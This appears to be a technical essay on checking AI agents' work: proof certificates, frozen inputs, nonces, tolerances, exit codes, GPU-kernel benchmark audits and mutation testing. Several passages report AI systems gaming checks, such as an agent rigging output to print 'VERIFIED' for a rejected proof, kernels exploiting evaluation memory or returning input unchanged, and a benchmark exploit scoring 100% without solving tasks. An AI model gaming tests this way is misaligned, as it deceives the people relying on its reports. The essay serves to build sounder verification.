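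One way to reduce false rejections is to have a language model recheck whatever the rules reject. Huang and colleagues found that this recovered about three percentage points of the correct answers, and that more than 94% of accepted answers were still right with every model they tried. But the combined verdict is no longer deterministic, and some models the researchers trained against such a checker learned to produce text that fooled it. Where the recipient can choose the format, it is better to avoid searching for the answer by requiring the agent to write it to a named field in a JSON file, which leaves much less to interpret.

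### Certificates

Some claims can't be checked against a known answer. Suppose an agent says that no staff rota satisfies all of a company's rules. If the agent had found a rota, anyone could check it against the rules, but a claim that none exists comes with no rota to check.

The programs that settle such questions are called solvers, and many can write a certificate, a proof that a much simpler program can check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four rules:

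1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y satisfies all four rules, and the certificate proves this in two steps. Step 5 derives x, citing rules 1 and 2. To verify it, the checker assumes x is false, so rule 1 makes y true, which breaks rule 2. Step 6 derives a contradiction, citing step 5, rule 3 and rule 4. x is true by step 5, so y is true by rule 3, which breaks rule 4.

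The solver may have searched for hours to find the proof, but the checker only follows the citations, so it can be a short program. Nobody has to trust the solver, because a wrong step fails the check. The checker may still reject a correct certificate, for example one that uses a kind of step it doesn't support.

The recipient has to trust the checker, but Philipp found faults in three existing checkers. One of them, lrat-check, accepted a final step that cited nothing, so a single line could "prove" that a solvable set of rules had no solution.

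Philipp had AI agents write new checkers and proofs that the checkers are sound. Nearly all the agents ran Claude Opus 5.5. Established tools then checked the proofs. A human reviewed the specifications, which define what the checkers must establish, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. For nearly every certificate format, separate agents wrote two checkers with different tools.

The main test used Verus, a program that verifies software using a solver called z3. Verifying 20 software packages required 3,726 answers from z3, and the new checkers certified all of them. The packages were Philipp's own, and three of them were the new checkers, so the result doesn't show how many answers would be certified for other people's code. Two other checkers each accepted 15,662 proofs from another solver, clingo. The faster of the two verified checkers for rules like those above ran about as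 fast as the fastest unverified one.

Differential testing then compared the two checkers for this kind of certificate on 14,555 cases. They agreed on every verdict, and neither accepted any of about 3,200 certificates that a sound checker must reject. However, the tests found six differences in how the checkers parsed files. The project resolved these with a single normative grammar for DIMACS, the text format solvers use to read such rules.

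### Why a proved checker still depends on its parser

The theorem about the faster checker shows where the parser comes in. If b is the file as a string of bytes, then

accepted ⇒ there is a formula f such that parse(b) = f and f has no solution.

The guarantee applies to f, the parser's output. If the parser misreads the file, the theorem is still true, but it is about a different problem from the one in the file.

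Philipp found this kind of error in drat-trim, a widely used checker without such a proof. The input had two compatible rules, 8 (statement 8 is true) and -010 (statement 10 is false). But drat-trim followed a programming convention in which a leading zero marks a base-eight number, so it read -010 as -8, meaning "statement 8 is false". It then found a contradiction and accepted a proof that no solution exists. Philipp's checkers read -010 as -10 and reject the proof. JSON prevents this misreading by forbidding leading zeros.

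The solver can also misread the input. In one test script, a temporary section required x = 1, the script then discarded that section, and a later line required x = 2. The right answer is that x = 2 works. A solver called Sundance ignored the commands that open and close the section, so it combined the two requirements and produced a valid proof that they conflict. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, but the script never imposed both requirements at once. A checker has to read the original input itself and confirm that the certificate is about that input.

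A parser can also be proved correct, as Philipp's DIMACS parser was. Someone must still check that the grammar it follows is the intended one, but a grammar is much shorter than a parser. Other parsers in the project have no such proof. One, which reads problems about fixed-length binary numbers and floating-point numbers, also has no second implementation to compare it with. An independent review found no fault in how it translated its input, but when the project planted 18 faults in it, the agents' tests missed 15. Three of those 15 could have made the checker accept a false claim, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". After the project added 101 tests, the suite caught all 18. The project wrote the new tests in response to these faults, so we can't tell how many others they would catch.

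Even two parsers inside the same project disagreed. One belonged to the component that checked that Verus had translated a program correctly, and the other to the component that certified the solver's answer. A reviewing agent constructed a name that the two parsers split differently, and the system then reported a false claim as both validated and certified. The agents' own tests had passed throughout. The fix gave both components the same rules for splitting text, and they then agreed on two million further generated inputs.

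Philipp also planted defects to see whether the project's safeguards would catch them. The verified checker rejected all five false certificates, but the ordinary code around the checkers missed all seven planted tests that could never fail and allowed two of three forbidden edits to a specification. Philipp fixed these gaps but retested with the same defects. Nearly all the agents also ran the same model, so an agent reviewing work could miss the same errors as the agent that wrote it.

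The proofs also did not cover the last step, printing the verdict. One agent altered the printing function so that a particular setting on the computer would replace the message. With that setting on, the checker printed "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected, although its exit code still correctly signalled failure.

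## Running the artifact: frozen inputs, nonces and exit codes

To check that totals.py adds up orders, the recipient has to run it on known input and compare its output with a reference output. Comparing hashes and parsing the file can't show this, because neither runs the script. Anyone who doubts the verdict should be able to repeat the run and get the same result. The checker must also test whether the script finished properly, usually by reading its exit code, a number that a program returns to its caller when it ends.

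### What has to stay fixed

An input is frozen if the recipient has fixed and recorded it, along with the random seed and environment, so that anyone can repeat the run exactly.

| What can vary | How it could change the result of totals.py | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Input files | Someone adds a row to orders.csv | Record the file's hash and make the file read-only |
| Random seed | The script estimates totals from a random sample of orders | Set the seed and record it |
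| Clock | The script counts only this month's orders | Give the run a fixed date |
| Locale (regional settings) | The script reads "1,250" as 1250 or as 1.25 | Set the locale explicitly |
| Library versions | A new version treats empty cells as zeros | Install exact versions |
| Hardware | Another processor adds decimals in a different order | Record the processor type and allow a small tolerance |
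| Network access | The script downloads today's exchange rates | Disconnect the run and supply a saved copy |

A container, which packages a program with its own files and settings, fixes several of these at once. But a container's label can point to different contents a few months later, so recording the hash of the container image is safer.

Some variation is harder to foresee. Python can go through a set of strings in a different order each time it starts, unless the user fixes the PYTHONHASHSEED setting. If totals.py keeps its region names in a set, north may come first in one run and south in the next.

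A check is worth running several times before anyone relies on it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas* with the official checkers of several coding-agent benchmarks. Over three runs, verdicts changed on 2 of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 3 of 113 tasks from DeepSWE gave unstable verdicts on the benchmark's own reference solution.

### One release, run 60 times

Lattice Substrate develops json-canon, a program that rewrites JSON in the canonical form of RFC 8785. The program must produce the same bytes on every computer, so the developer supported a February 2026 release with five recorded runs in each of 12 environments. All 60 runs produced identical digests.

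Six of the 12 environments were containers with different versions of Linux that shared one kernel, the core of the operating system. The other six were virtual machines, which run their own kernels. All 12 used x86_64 processors, and the developer tests arm64 processors separately.

The developer packed the program and its test cases into one archive, built so that the same contents always give the same hash. Each run started the program afresh and recorded four digests, one each for the canonical output, the results of the program's verification mode, the types of error and the exit codes. A differing digest shows which kind of behaviour changed. The release check also rehashes the current program and archive, so evidence from an old build can't be mistaken for evidence about a new one.

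This evidence covers one build of the program, on one set of inputs, in the listed environments. As the developer acknowledges, it doesn't extend to other builds, other versions of Linux or future compilers. It also doesn't show that the output is correct or rule out rare variation. If a fault occurred at random in one run out of 100, there would be about a 55% chance (0.99^60) that none of the 60 runs showed it.

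### Comparing within a tolerance

Exact agreement is too strict for some calculations. Computers usually store decimals in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that divides a long sum among several threads may combine their results in whatever order the threads finish, so the last few digits of the sum can change from run to run on the same computer.

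A checker can allow for this by accepting an output x if it is close enough to the reference y:

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, says that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, applies this rule. The absolute tolerance a matters most when the reference is near zero, and the relative tolerance r matters most when the reference is large. GPU kernels are small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in machine learning.

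*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes a = r = 0.01 as a common setting for checking such kernels. That setting accepts an output of zero when the reference is 0.005. It permits a difference of 1.21 when the reference is 120, so it would accept 119 as the total for the north region.

For sums of decimals, Shah and Shrestha derive the tolerance from the way rounding errors build up. They set it at about

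4 × ε × √N × scale,

where N is the number of terms, scale is the size of the values, and ε is the relative precision of the number format, about 1.2 × 10^-7 for 32-bit numbers. The square root appears because rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. For 10,000 terms of size 1, the tolerance is about 0.00005, which is 200 times stricter than 0.01.

A stricter tolerance catches more errors but can reject correct work. Shah and Shrestha cite a companion paper in which Sarkar set tolerances by measuring the errors of correct kernels. Detection of faulty cases rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, while false rejections rose from none to 20 out of 1,882.

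A checker that rejects an output when its difference from the expected value exceeds the tolerance will accept NaN ("not a number"), whatever the tolerance, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The checker should instead accept an output only when the difference is within the tolerance, and compare the positions of NaN and infinity separately.

### Inputs that the submitter can't predict

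If the agent can see the frozen test file while it works, it can write a script that gives correct results only for that file. Fresh random inputs would prevent this, but then nobody could repeat the run that led to the verdict.

The inputs need to be unpredictable only until the agent submits its work, and repeatable only afterwards. A nonce, a value that the checker uses once and the agent doesn't know before submitting, makes both possible.

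1. The agent submits the artifact, and the recipient hashes everything in the delivery.
2. The checker draws a nonce from the computer's secure random-number generator.
3. A generator, which the recipient fixed beforehand, turns the nonce into test inputs.
4. The checker runs the artifact and a trusted reference program on those inputs, in a frozen environment.
5. The checker compares the outputs and records the nonce, the hashes, the outputs and the verdict.

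To get a separate seed for each input, the checker can compute

seed i = H(d, n, i),

where H is a hash function, d is the digest of the delivery, n is the nonce and i is the number of the input. Anyone who has the delivery, the nonce, the generator and the reference program can then recreate every test.

Sarkar's system derives its inputs from a recorded master seed in a similar way, and rerunning the failures it flagged reproduced the verdicts exactly. It also stores the complete input for each failure, which is sensible because a later version of the generator could turn the same seed into different inputs.

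The artifact should receive only the inputs. If it can also read the reference outputs or the reference program during the run, the nonce no longer helps.

### How many inputs are enough

Suppose a wrong program agrees with the reference on a share p of the inputs that the generator can draw. It passes one random input with probability p, and k independent ones with probability

p × p × … × p = p^k.

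The checker needs more than ln L / ln p inputs to bring the chance of passing below a limit L. For p = 0.9 and a limit of 1%, the formula gives 43.7, so 44 inputs are enough. The chance of passing is 1.08% with 43 inputs and 0.97% with 44.

| Share of inputs on which the wrong program agrees | Inputs needed for less than a 1% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 44 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |

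Random testing is therefore good at catching errors that affect many inputs, but it often misses rare ones. The 1% is the chance that a particular wrong program passes. The chance that a passing program is wrong also depends on what share of the submitted programs were wrong.

The share p depends on the input generator as well as the program. For example, the faulty totals.py overwrites a region's total at each new row. If the generator gives every region a single row, the script's output is always correct, so p is 1 and no number of inputs will expose the mistake. To expose it, the generator has to give some regions more than one row.

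Sarkar found the same effect with a faulty kernel for softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one. The kernel processed its data in blocks and mishandled any partial block at the end. It failed on 13 of 30 inputs with random sizes and on 6 of 10 with awkward sizes, but on none of the 10 with regular sizes such as 256.

Repeated submissions also weaken the test. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing and the agent submits it 100 times, with a new nonce each time, it passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The recipient should therefore limit the number of attempts or use more inputs.

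### Why the artifact's hash is a weak seed

Using the artifact's own hash as the seed instead of a nonce might seem simpler. The inputs would change with every version of the program, and anyone could recompute them later.

But the submitter can also recompute the inputs before submitting. If the program fails, the submitter can add a space to a comment, which changes the hash and therefore the inputs, and try again. If the generator and the reference are public, the submitter can do this without the recipient seeing any failed attempts. A program with p = 0.9 tested on 44 inputs would need about 103 variants on average, which a laptop could test quickly if the program is fast.

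An agent could do this without intending to deceive, by editing and rerunning a public check until it passes.

To block the search by making a submitter try about 2^128 variants, as many as it takes to find a SHA-256 collision, the checker would need 843 inputs instead of 44. With a nonce drawn after submission, each submission gets only one attempt.

### A test with a proved error rate

For most programs p is unknown, so p^k shows how the error shrinks but not how large it is. Freivalds' test is an exception. It checks whether C is the product of A and B, where all three are matrices, or tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns.

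Multiplying A and B in the standard way takes about n³ multiplications. Instead, the checker draws a column r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so the whole test takes about 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

Here is a small example:

| A | B | Correct product | Claimed product C |
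|---|---|---|---|
| rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) | rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) | rows (19, 22) and (43, 50) | rows (19, 22) and (43, 51) |

If r is (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the checker accepts the wrong product. Two of the four possible choices of r, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

A wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Row i of Dr is that entry times r_j, plus terms that don't depend on r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two values of r_j can make the sum zero. A wrong C therefore passes k independent rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds.

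A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact. With floating-point numbers, the checker has to allow a tolerance, so very small errors may pass. The proof also assumes that the submitter committed to C before the checker drew r. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass.

### What an exit code says

Any exit code other than zero signals a failure, and some values point to the cause. The table gives some common codes on Linux.

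| Exit code | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program ended and reported success |
| 1 | An ordinary failure, including an unhandled error in Python |
| 5, from the Python test runner pytest | The runner found no tests |
| 124, from the `timeout` command | The program ran too long |
| 127 | The shell couldn't find the command |
| 137 | The system killed the program with signal 9, often because memory ran out |
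| 139 | The program crashed with signal 11 after a memory error |

When a signal terminates a program, the shell reports an exit code of 128 plus the signal number. The caller normally receives only values from 0 to 255, and larger numbers wrap around. A checker that uses its exit code to report the number of errors would therefore return 0 for a file with 256 errors.

An exit code of 0 doesn't mean that the output is right. If totals.py writes north 50 and then ends normally, its exit code is 0. A zero from a test runner doesn't mean that any tests ran, either. Pytest has a special code for an empty run, but Go's test command returns 0 for a package with no test files. Lattice Substrate's release check has a similar gap, because it is skipped unless a setting gives the location of the evidence. This keeps it from interfering with everyday testing, but if a release script omitted the setting,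 Go would report success even though the evidence hadn't been checked.

Chaining commands can also hide a failure. Suppose an agent runs this command to save the script's messages in a log:

`python totals.py | tee run.log`

By default, the shell returns the exit code of the last command in a pipeline. If totals.py crashes, `tee` still copies its messages successfully, so the pipeline returns 0. In bash, `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails. This option can cause false alarms, for example when a program stops early because the next command has read all the lines it needs.

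A non-zero exit code can also be ambiguous. Suppose the recipient's checker, check.py, exits with code 1 when the totals are wrong. Python also returns 1 if check.py crashes because of a bug or a library it can't load. Someone who tests the checker on a deliberately wrong file and gets a 1 may think it caught the error when it crashed before opening the file.

It helps to use separate exit codes, such as 0 for "accept" and 10 for "reject", and to treat every other code as "no verdict". The checker can also write a short result file with the artifact's hash and the number of comparisons it made. The calling program should require both the right exit code and a comparison count above zero.

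### Separating the checker from the program

None of these codes can be trusted if the program under test can set them. Some test runners load the submitted code into their own process. If that code ends the process with exit code 0, the run can look successful even though the tests never finished.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could change, and relied on the output. It is safer to run the artifact in one place and have a checker compare its output somewhere the artifact can't reach.

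EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, works this way. It tests how well agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold and transfer money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 flaws from 40 security audits.

When the task is to exploit a flaw, the agent attacks a contract on a private test blockchain. The system then replays the agent's transactions in order in a separate grading container and checks the resulting state, such as account balances. The same transactions from the same starting point produce the same balances, so anyone can repeat the grading. The agent's claim to have taken the money doesn't affect the result. The system also blocks unsafe commands, which matters because test blockchains often let developers set an account's balance directly.

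*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that when the task is to repair a contract, the original tests must still pass and the tests that carry out the attack must fail. An attack could also fail because the repaired contract no longer compiles, which is another failure with the wrong cause. The original tests guard against this, and OpenAI made sure that every flaw could be repaired without breaking compilation.

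EVMbench's replay has limits. It runs transactions one after another, so the benchmark leaves out attacks that depend on exact timing. It also starts from a clean blockchain instead of a copy of the real one. EVMbench grades the task of finding flaws without the replay, by having a language model compare the agent's report with the known flaws.

### Checkers written by a model

Many tasks don't come with a checker. The Veritas system has a coding agent write one before any solution exists. For two benchmarks of command-line work, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the agent must deliver a script that runs in the container after another agent has finished the task. The script exits with code 0 if the task is complete and a nonzero code otherwise.

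Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared these scripts with the official checkers, using reference solutions, containers in which nobody had done any work, and solutions that they had cut short or corrupted. They excluded official verdicts that they found to be wrong. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the two verdicts agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. They counted a missing verdict as a wrong one.

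| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 |

All these agents used the same model, GLM-5.2. The leads are small, and each setup ran only once. On a different benchmark, two runs of the same setup differed by as much as 0.083. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on both benchmarks.

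On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas scripts rejected 97% of the untouched containers and 89% of the cut or corrupted solutions that the official tests rejected, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Crashes don't explain most of this shortfall, since only 7 of the 189 test cases ended without a verdict. A non-zero exit code from one of these scripts is therefore weak evidence that the work is wrong.

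The contract has no exit code for "no verdict", so a script that breaks can look like one that rejects. Veritas partly makes up for this by testing each script before delivery. It searches the output for signs of a crash and checks whether the script accepts work known to be wrong. If it finds either problem, the agent gets one chance to write a replacement.

A checker's verdict can depend on where its expected answer comes from. In one task, the agent had to predict the positions of a certain feature in six proteins. A checker from another coding agent, Qwen Code, used its own rule to guess the answer and required an exact match. The guess was wrong, so the checker rejected the only correct solution. The Veritas checker tested only the form of the answer and whether each position held the right amino acid. It accepted the correct solution, but it would also accept many wrong ones.

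The other task was to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from sensor signals. An ordinary agent's checker ran the program only on signals from an undamaged plate, where there was no correct location to compare with. It accepted a placeholder that always gave the centre of the plate. The Veritas checker altered the signals to imitate damage at three points and required an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder was 5.7 cm off and failed. Because the checker set the damage locations itself, it didn't need the answers to the official tests.

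### GPU kernels: how a run can pass for the wrong reason

Checks of AI-written GPU kernels failed in several of these ways in 2025. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, tests whether models can write faster replacements for PyTorch operations. It originally checked each kernel by comparing its output with PyTorch's on random inputs. According to Sarkar, it used five inputs, all with the same dimensions.

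In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that it said could make such operations 10 to 100 times faster. After outside researchers failed to confirm the gains, the company admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

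*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a related fault. Some kernels did no work, but the checker read their output from memory that still held the reference result, so it compared the reference with itself and found a perfect match.

Some of the benchmark's tasks were also faulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 of them when it repeated the benchmark. Some had outputs so close to zero that the tolerance of 0.01 would accept almost any small number. Others had the same answer for every input. The average of a softmax over n numbers, for example, is always 1/n. When Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks from their own results at Sakana AI, their average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025).

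The repairs mostly made the inputs more varied. The Stanford lab rewrote tasks so that their outputs would depend on the inputs, and added more random distributions. Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that tests kernels with several starting states and input settings.

The lab also suggested comparing a kernel's speed with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the number format used, so the job takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner can't have done the full calculation in the standard way on that hardware. The lab still recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because new exploits tend to appear after each fix.

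*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports one such shortcut from tests of newer models in May 2026. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the input had the dimensions used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged. It passed, with an apparent speedup of 374 times, because none of the test numbers were negative. More inputs of the same kind would never have exposed the shortcut, since p was 1.

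The researchers therefore ran every kernel on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and -1. These tests affected the results on 11.6% of the problems. The tests and a fairer PyTorch baseline together reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The baseline accounted for more of the drop than the tests did.

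Researchers disagree about whether to vary the dimensions as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues keep them fixed because writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to make it faster. Sarkar varies them, which caught all nine kernels with planted bugs that a fixed-size check had accepted and still passed all 15 correct ones. The test needs to vary the dimensions if a kernel is offered as a general replacement, since it has to work at other sizes, but not if it was written for a single model with fixed sizes.

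The failure rate in the largest of these audits also depends on how a correct kernel is defined. Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 kernels that were recorded as having passed the checks of a public dataset, and found that 39.5% would have failed at any tolerance. Most of these failures came from one test, in which the kernel turned a NaN or an infinity into an ordinary number where PyTorch would have passed it on. Without that test, the rate was 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha count replacing these values as an error because the kernels were supposed to be exact substitutes for PyTorch operations, and a NaN is often a sign that a calculation has gone wrong.

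## Changing the input and corrupting the output

In a negative test, someone deliberately makes a change that should alter the result. The test fails if the result stays the same. One example is multiplying the test data by -1, which exposes GPT-5.5's shortcut for ReLU.

Changing the input tests the artifact. If the recipient raises the second order in orders.csv from 50 to 60 and runs totals.py again, the north total must become 130 and the south total must stay at 80. A script with the old totals typed into it will still write 120 for north.

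Corrupting the output tests the checker. The recipient changes 120 to 121 in a correct totals.json and runs the checker, which must reject the file. This test doesn't require running totals.py.

The two are easy to confuse. Suppose someone edits orders.csv but forgets to rerun totals.py, and the checker rejects totals.json because it is out of date. The rejection is good evidence about the checker but not about totals.py, which hasn't run on the new data.

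Both tests also need a control, a harmless change that must not affect the verdict. Reordering the rows of orders.csv doesn't alter the totals, so the script must produce the same numbers and the checker must still accept them. A checker that rejects everything would pass every corruption test but fail this control. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being checked. Row order would matter if the script were supposed to report the latest order in each region.

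### Choosing the changes

Changing the input is a useful check even when nobody knows the right answer. Someone who can't work out the total for north can still predict that raising a north order by 10 will raise the total by 10. Testers call this metamorphic testing. The standard example is that sin(π − x) must equal sin x for every x.

The prediction is a weaker check than a reference output, so it matters which row the tester changes. The table shows the total for north from three versions of totals.py.

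| Script | Original orders (70, 50) | Raise 50 to 60 | Raise 70 to 80 | Swap the two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | 130 | 130 | 120 |
| Totals typed in | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Overwrites the total at each row | 50 | 60 | 50 | 70 |

The script with typed-in totals fails both increases but passes the row swap. The overwriting script passes the first increase, because its wrong total also rises by 10, but fails the second increase and the row swap. A tester who compared the result with 130 would catch both faulty scripts with either increase.

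The recipient should make these changes in a copy of orders.csv, because the original must keep its hash. The agent should not know which row is chosen until it submits. The recipient could, for example, use the nonce to choose the row.

Corruptions need the same care, because even a weak checker will reject some of them. Here are five checkers for totals.json, with three corrupted files and one harmless change.

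| Contents of totals.json | Schema only | Totals must add up to 200 | Numbers within a tolerance of 0.01 | Exact numbers | Exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north 50, south 80 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| north 80, south 120 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| north 121, south 80 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| south 80, north 120 (harmless) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

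Only the comparison of exact numbers gets all four right. The tolerance, a common setting for GPU kernels, is too loose to catch a difference of 1. But if the exact comparison loops over the regions in the delivered file, it will accept a file without south, or an empty file without comparing anything. Deleting an entry is therefore worth including among the corruptions.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing uses deliberate faults to measure a program's tests. Richard Lipton proposed the idea as a student in 1971 and published it with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward in 1978. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

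To kill a mutant, a test has to run the changed line, the change has to produce a different value, and that value has to reach something the test checks. The overwriting script is a mutant of the correct totals.py, with "add to the total" changed to "set the total". Every order runs that line, but the value differs only once a region has a second order. Even then, a test that checks only whether totals.json exists would miss the change.

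*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns a if a < b and b otherwise. The table shows three mutants and two possible tests.

| Change | Test with a = 1, b = 2 (right answer 1) | Test with a = 2, b = 1 (right answer 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace < with > | Returns 2, killed | Returns 2, killed |
| Always return b | Returns 2, killed | Returns 1, survives |
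| Replace < with ≤ | Returns 1, survives | Returns 1, survives |

No test can kill the last mutant. It differs from the original only when a equals b, and then both versions return the same number. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) leaves such mutants out of the score:

mutation score = killed / (all − equivalent).

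With the first test alone, the score is 2 / (3 − 1), or 100%. With the second alone, it is 50%. Leaving the equivalent mutant in the denominator would lower these scores to 67% and 33%. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone often has to inspect the survivors by hand.

The same terms apply to data. A totals.json containing 121 is a mutant of an output, and the checker should kill it. The file that lists south first is a deliberate equivalent mutant. Equivalent mutants are a nuisance in ordinary mutation testing, but here they serve as the harmless control, which the checker should accept.

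### Do artificial faults stand in for real ones?

A mutation score is useful only if tests that catch small artificial faults also catch real ones. The usual argument is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests that catch small faults will usually catch larger ones too.

Early comparisons supported this. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) credits the first comparison to Daran and Thévenod-Fosse, who found that mutants and real faults produced similar errors and failures. Andrews (2005) also found that mutants resembled real faults, but that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones.

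*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali et al., 2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, and differences in code coverage did not explain the correlation.

The largest study comes from Google, which has shown mutants to its programmers during code review since 2014. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had already fixed. For each bug, the study mutated the lines affected by the fix and looked for mutants that survived the tests in the buggy version but were killed once developers added tests with the fix. It found at least one such mutant for 1,043 bugs, about 70%. For those bugs, a tool that reported surviving mutants could have pointed to the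 missing test before the bug was introduced. The study can't show that the programmer would have acted on the report.

The researchers also examined 50 of the 459 bugs without such a mutant. For 27, a stronger or additional type of mutation might have helped. For the other 23, they saw no suitable mutation, for example because the bug lay in a configuration or a higher-level specification. They concluded that mutation testing helps assess whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm. For example, no mutant of totals.py would reveal that the user wanted cancelled orders left out.

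The score is also an uncertain guide to how well a test suite finds real faults. Larger suites tend to catch more mutants and more real faults simply because they have more tests, and researchers still disagree about how strongly the two are linked after controlling for suite size. Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon, who studied mutants of 3,902 faulty programs from an online contest, warn that the choice of mutants can also change a study's conclusions.

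Mutation testing is therefore more useful for finding gaps in the tests than for showing that none remain. A surviving mutant that isn't equivalent to the original is a specific fault that the tests miss, whether or not mutants resemble real faults in general, but a high mutation score is harder to interpret.

### When the expected answer moves with the fault

Corrupting a finished output may not reveal a serious defect in a checker. Suppose the checker computes the expected totals using the adding function from totals.py, which it imports. If someone changes 120 to 121 in totals.json, the checker still computes 120 and correctly rejects the file. But if someone breaks the function so that it overwrites instead of adding, the script writes 50, the checker also computes 50, and the faulty script passes. To find this defect, the tester has to mutate the program and rerun everything.

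Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found several such checkers in an air traffic control simulator. One of them tested the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that an aircraft flies while it waits to land. A mutant lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots. The turn radius grows with the square of the speed, so the pattern shrank to

(200/230)² ≈ 0.76

of its proper width. The checker allowed a deviation of only 6%, but it accepted a pattern that was 24% too narrow, because it computed the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed.

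The simulator had 12 test suites of this general type, which check properties of a flight instead of individual answers. Across 366 mutants in four modules, they killed only three that the ordinary hand-written tests had missed. Canedo then changed where the expected values came from. In the holding-pattern tests, making those values independent of the simulator's code raised the number of mutants killed from 12 to 21 of 46, with no added assertions. When Canedo introduced the same dependence into an independent checker for another module, it no longer killed 4 of 19 mutants.

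Canedo predicted these effects before measuring them, which makes the explanation more convincing. But all the measurements come from one system and one author, so they don't show how common the defect is. Canedo had previously tried each checker on one hand-picked fault. According to the paper, this wasn't enough because the person who picked the fault had also written the checker and had the same blind spots.

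### SWR: programs that ignore their input

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses both negative tests on a large scale. It presents SWR, a collection of 3,000 tasks for training agents, built from 500 workflows. A workflow here is an existing program that turns an input into an output, such as a simulation or a tool for analysing biological sequences.

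Each task works as follows.

1. The system runs the workflow on several inputs and records the outputs.
2. It gives the agent some of these pairs as public examples, about five per task, with a description of the inputs.
3. The agent writes a program that should behave like the workflow, without seeing the workflow's code.
4. The checker runs the agent's program on hidden inputs, about three per task, and compares the results with the workflow's own.

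In one illustration, the public example is a gear with six teeth and the hidden one has eighteen. A program that copies the public example will draw the wrong gear in the hidden test. The workflow supplies all the reference outputs, so nobody has to write an answer key. A pass therefore means that the program behaved like the workflow on those inputs, including any mistakes the workflow makes.

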